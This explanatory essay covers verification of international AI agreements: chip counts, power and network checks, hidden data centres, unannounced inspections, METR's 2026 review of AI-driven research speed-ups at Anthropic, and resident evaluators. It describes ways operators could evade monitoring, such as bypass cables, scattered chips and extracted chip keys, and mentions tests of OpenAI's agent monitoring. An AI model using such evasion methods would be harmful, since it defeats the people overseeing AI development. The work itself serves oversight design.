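When a test covers dangerous abilities, the model's answers may be the most sensitive material. If a model passes a test of whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, the record of the test contains that help. An inspectorate that tested every large developer would accumulate such records, and a leak would spread the knowledge it was trying to contain. Keeping the answers in the secure hardware or the sealed facility, and releasing only a score, would prevent this. But an operator accused of breaking the limit will want to know which answers counted against it, so the facility would have to store them under both sides' seals until any dispute was over.

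## What AI inspectors would still need to see

An electricity meter measures only the power that flows through it, so its readings will look normal even if an operator runs a second cable around it. Every measurement of AI work depends on physical facts like whether a cable bypasses the meter, and someone has to visit the data centre to check them.

### Counting the chips

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The first goal in MIRI's *Summary* of the paper is to know where the AI chips are. Inspectors would visit data centres to count the chips, examine them for tampering, audit the site's security and set up cameras.

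The count could follow the IAEA's practice with cylinders. The operator would declare the serial number and position of every chip. Inspectors would then count all the servers, open a random sample, and check the chips' serial numbers against the declaration and the manufacturer's sales records. If each server holds eight chips, the example data centre with 100,000 chips has 12,500 servers. The operator would also have to promptly log each replacement of a failed chip, as an enrichment plant logs cylinders in its mailbox.

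Chips are separate items, so an honest count has no measurement error, but it must be nearly complete. An inspector who overlooked 1% of the 100,000 chips would miss 1,000, which at peak speed could perform about 3.2 × 10^25 operations in a year, more than three times the European Union's threshold.

Checking for tampering is harder. An inspector who opens a server can see an extra circuit board or a cable that isn't on the drawings, but not a change to the chip's software or its microscopic circuits. Baker and colleagues write that comparing a scanned chip with its published design still needs research.

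### Following the cables

Inspectors would check the power supply by following the cables from the grid connection through the switchboards to the racks. Backup generators need particular attention, because one that joins the supply after the meter could run chips without affecting the reading. Inspectors could also add up the readings from the switchboard meters and compare the total with the main meter, allowing for losses in between.

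A large hidden power supply would be hard to overlook. Meta's 150-megawatt site uses about 1.8 kilowatts for each of its 83,000 chips. At that rate, the roughly 4,000 chips needed for a year-long run of 10^26 operations would draw about 7 megawatts, which would require heavy cables or several large generators.

Network cables are much easier to hide. One optical fibre can carry 100 gigabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in 80 seconds. Inspectors would have to account for every fibre that crosses the outer wall, confirm that it runs through the gateway that records traffic, and seal the unused sockets. Guards would also have to search people leaving, since a terabyte fits on a thumb-sized drive.

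Cables inside the building can help show what the chips are able to do together. MIRI notes that large training runs need fast links between groups of chips, and that an agreement could limit the speed of these links. An undeclared cable joining two groups would be like a pipe joining two cascades in an enrichment plant. But this check may lose its value. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that developers will learn to train large models across distant sites with little loss of efficiency. If they do, slow links would no longer prevent a large run.

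### Guarding the sensors and witnessing the recordings

After inspectors trace the cables, they need some assurance that nobody will change them before the next visit. They could seal the switchboard doors and meter housings, and point cameras at the sensors but away from the screens. According to Baker and colleagues, engineers still have to design tamper-proof server enclosures.

A genuine sensor can also be in the wrong place. If the operator moved a coil from one chip's power cable to its neighbour's, the inspector would receive real readings from the wrong chip. To test for this, the inspector could pick a chip at random, ask the operator to run a short, distinctive job on it, and check whether the sensor assigned to that chip responds.

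Signature checks need recordings of declared work, and MIRI suggests giving inspectors temporary access to sample workloads to make them. Both sides could choose a server at random, disconnect it from the network and restart it with software that the inspector has reviewed. They would then run the declared job while the sensor recorded it, and repeat this on other days, because Kimpson found that recordings from a single day caused many false alarms. By being in the room, the inspector can confirm only that the sensor is connected to that server and that no other cable is, and would rely on the software review to judge what the chip is computing.

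### Looking for data centres that nobody declared

All of this covers only known sites. Baker and colleagues treat ruling out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips as a separate task. An earlier survey by Akash Wasil and colleagues, *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), describes ten methods of detecting unauthorised data centres or training. Several, including remote sensing, energy monitoring, and the study of customs and financial records, need little or no cooperation from the suspected country.

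A site with 4,000 chips would use about as much power as a medium-sized factory, so its electricity use alone might not reveal it. If the operator divided the chips among 40 buildings, each building would need about 180 kilowatts, roughly what a large supermarket uses. MIRI warns that watching only the big data centres would encourage cheats to spread their training this way, and recommends tracking the chips themselves.

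Inspectors could keep a national balance of chips, much like the balance of uranium at a plant:

Missing chips = opening stock + chips made or imported − chips exported or destroyed − chips counted

The result should be zero, apart from clerical mistakes. The opening stock is the least reliable figure, because companies had sold large numbers of chips before anyone proposed tracking them. Inspectors would also have to watch old chips being destroyed, because otherwise an operator could declare working chips as scrap.

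Chips could also help to prove their location. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within five milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 500 kilometres away. The operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. However, the operator can defeat the check by extracting the secret key with which the chip signs its replies and using it in another machine closer to the server. MIRI says current chips are not built to stop a well-funded attacker from doing this.

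People may be the best source of information on hidden sites. Baker and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and work by national intelligence agencies. A secret data centre needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might reveal it. How well this works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Evidence from a foreign intelligence agency can also be hard for anyone else to check.

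### What could start now

The surveys give quite different impressions of how soon states could verify an agreement:

| Source | Usable now or with little preparation | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Visits to count chips, check for tampering and install cameras | Chips that securely report their own location or work, and reliable tests of models |
| Baker and colleagues | Some assurance from whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Secure chips, network taps, and sensors with the analysis behind them |
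| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to pool resources for a shared project | Rules on data centre computation, after about five years of serious effort |

Much of the difference comes from what each group means by verification. MIRI thinks inspectors could visit a site almost immediately, and such a visit would establish how many chips the site has. Harack and colleagues ask whether a state could prove that its chips had followed a rule, and conclude that today it could not.

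Researchers disagree about how much intelligence work can verify. Baker and colleagues consider it one of six layers of verification, each of which could in its full form verify compliance by itself. Harack and colleagues expect satellites and spies to reveal the broad pattern of a rival's investment in chips and power, but say that states cannot reliably learn what another state's computers are doing. The second view seems safer to assume when designing an agreement, because intelligence successes are hard to plan for.

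### An unannounced visit to a data centre

MIRI cites START, the American and Russian arms treaties, as a precedent for site visits. Inspectors came at short notice to count missiles and warheads, and the host could cover the warheads to hide their design. Limited frequency unannounced access (LFUA), the rule for entering centrifuge halls, is a closer precedent for a commercial plant full of secret equipment.

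In a data centre visit modelled on LFUA, inspectors might give two hours' notice, and escorts would take them along an agreed route past the racks, the switchboards and the room where outside fibres enter. The operator would switch off or cover screens and hide labels that identified customers. Inspectors would bring no phones or storage devices and connect nothing to a server. They would compare the cabling with reference photographs kept on site under both sides' seals, then open a few randomly chosen servers to check serial numbers.

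The ban on copying would matter more at an AI developer than at an enrichment plant, because a visitor could leave with a complete model but not with a working centrifuge plant. At one gigabyte a second, a visitor with a drive and access to an unguarded port could copy a one-terabyte model in about 17 minutes.

Two hours is too short to move 500 servers or rebuild the network, but the operator could stop a forbidden training run in seconds. Inspectors would therefore need the power record as well as visits. If a load that had run for weeks disappeared ten minutes after they called, the meter would show it, and they could ask for an explanation.

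A larger difficulty is that a person looking at a computer learns almost nothing about what it computes. Inspectors in a cascade hall can look for reconnected pipes, but the same chips can switch from training a model to answering customers' questions with no change to the cabling. Inspectors in a data centre would see the same racks during either task.

Random visits could also miss a training run entirely. At half their peak speed, the 100,000 chips in the example could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 23 days. The chance of at least one visit during the run would be about 59% with 14 random visits a year, and about 22% with four. Even an inspector who came during the run would probably not notice it. A rule like LFUA could confirm that the chips, cables and sensors are as declared. The other measurements depend on that confirmation, but it could not replace them.

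### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The people who have learned most about an AI developer from inside did so by reading records and talking to staff. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and the use of AI. It accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

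METR saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and the dates when most employees could start using each one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try those models itself. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between safety and improving its models' abilities.

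Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

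Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the version METR read gave a best estimate slightly under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

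The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, so no measurement could have settled whether the company was above or below 2. Readers did not know how uncertain the company itself was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An earlier METR review (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey.

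Readers can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", as quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered.

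That reason resembles the argument for hiding centrifuges, since the evidence of faster progress may show a rival how to achieve it. But the two inspectorates have different powers. If a state uses managed access to hide too much, the IAEA can take the matter to its Board. METR had no such recourse when Anthropic dropped the check on computation, and it acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

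### What outsiders could have measured

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, so an inspector with a perfect meter on every chip would have had no reason to suspect the acceleration from the amount of computation. The meters might have shown that research experiments were taking up more of the chips' work, but not whether the experiments were succeeding.

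Public benchmark scores would have shown more, since anyone could plot the scores of released models by date and look for a steeper trend. But the plot would have left out unreleased models already in use inside the company, which were part of the reason a lasting change seemed more likely than a single jump. Outsiders would also have had little basis for judging how much of any speed-up came from AI, and even Anthropic's staff disagreed about that.

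Inside information can mislead as well. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave this very little weight, because a researcher who sets up experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiments may fail. An evaluator needs enough expertise to understand why individuals could work 12 times faster while overall progress becomes only twice as fast.

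### Evaluators who stay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that each leading developer give outside evaluators this kind of access permanently. The evaluators would have "employee-like access" to check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

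Anthropic committed to the idea at once. In October it gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, but kept the power to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess.

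In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation with five elements: required risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, resident evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the general pace of development. The timing was partly political. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress, where AI legislation had largely stalled.

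David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. The worry has some basis, because a company of Anthropic's size can easily host a few evaluators and answer their questions, while a small competitor might struggle. A law could reduce the problem by applying only to developers above a certain size.

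Resident evaluators could also lose their independence because the company they evaluate might hire them. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without the conflict to review that person's work. Evaluators who spend years in a company's offices, and whose best alternative employer may be that company, will face the same temptation repeatedly.

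The US government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. In September, six companies signed a White House accord that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described as an invitation to "police yourselves". In early December the six (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. OpenAI had already let two groups, METR and Redwood Research, spend three weeks testing how it monitors its own AI agents. The groups found weaknesses, and OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified the repairs.

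In all these arrangements the company chooses its evaluator, usually an American one. Under an agreement between rival states, the operator would have to admit inspectors it has good reason to distrust. Few governments would give a rival's inspectors desks and company laptops, so a treaty is least likely to provide the most informative kind of access.
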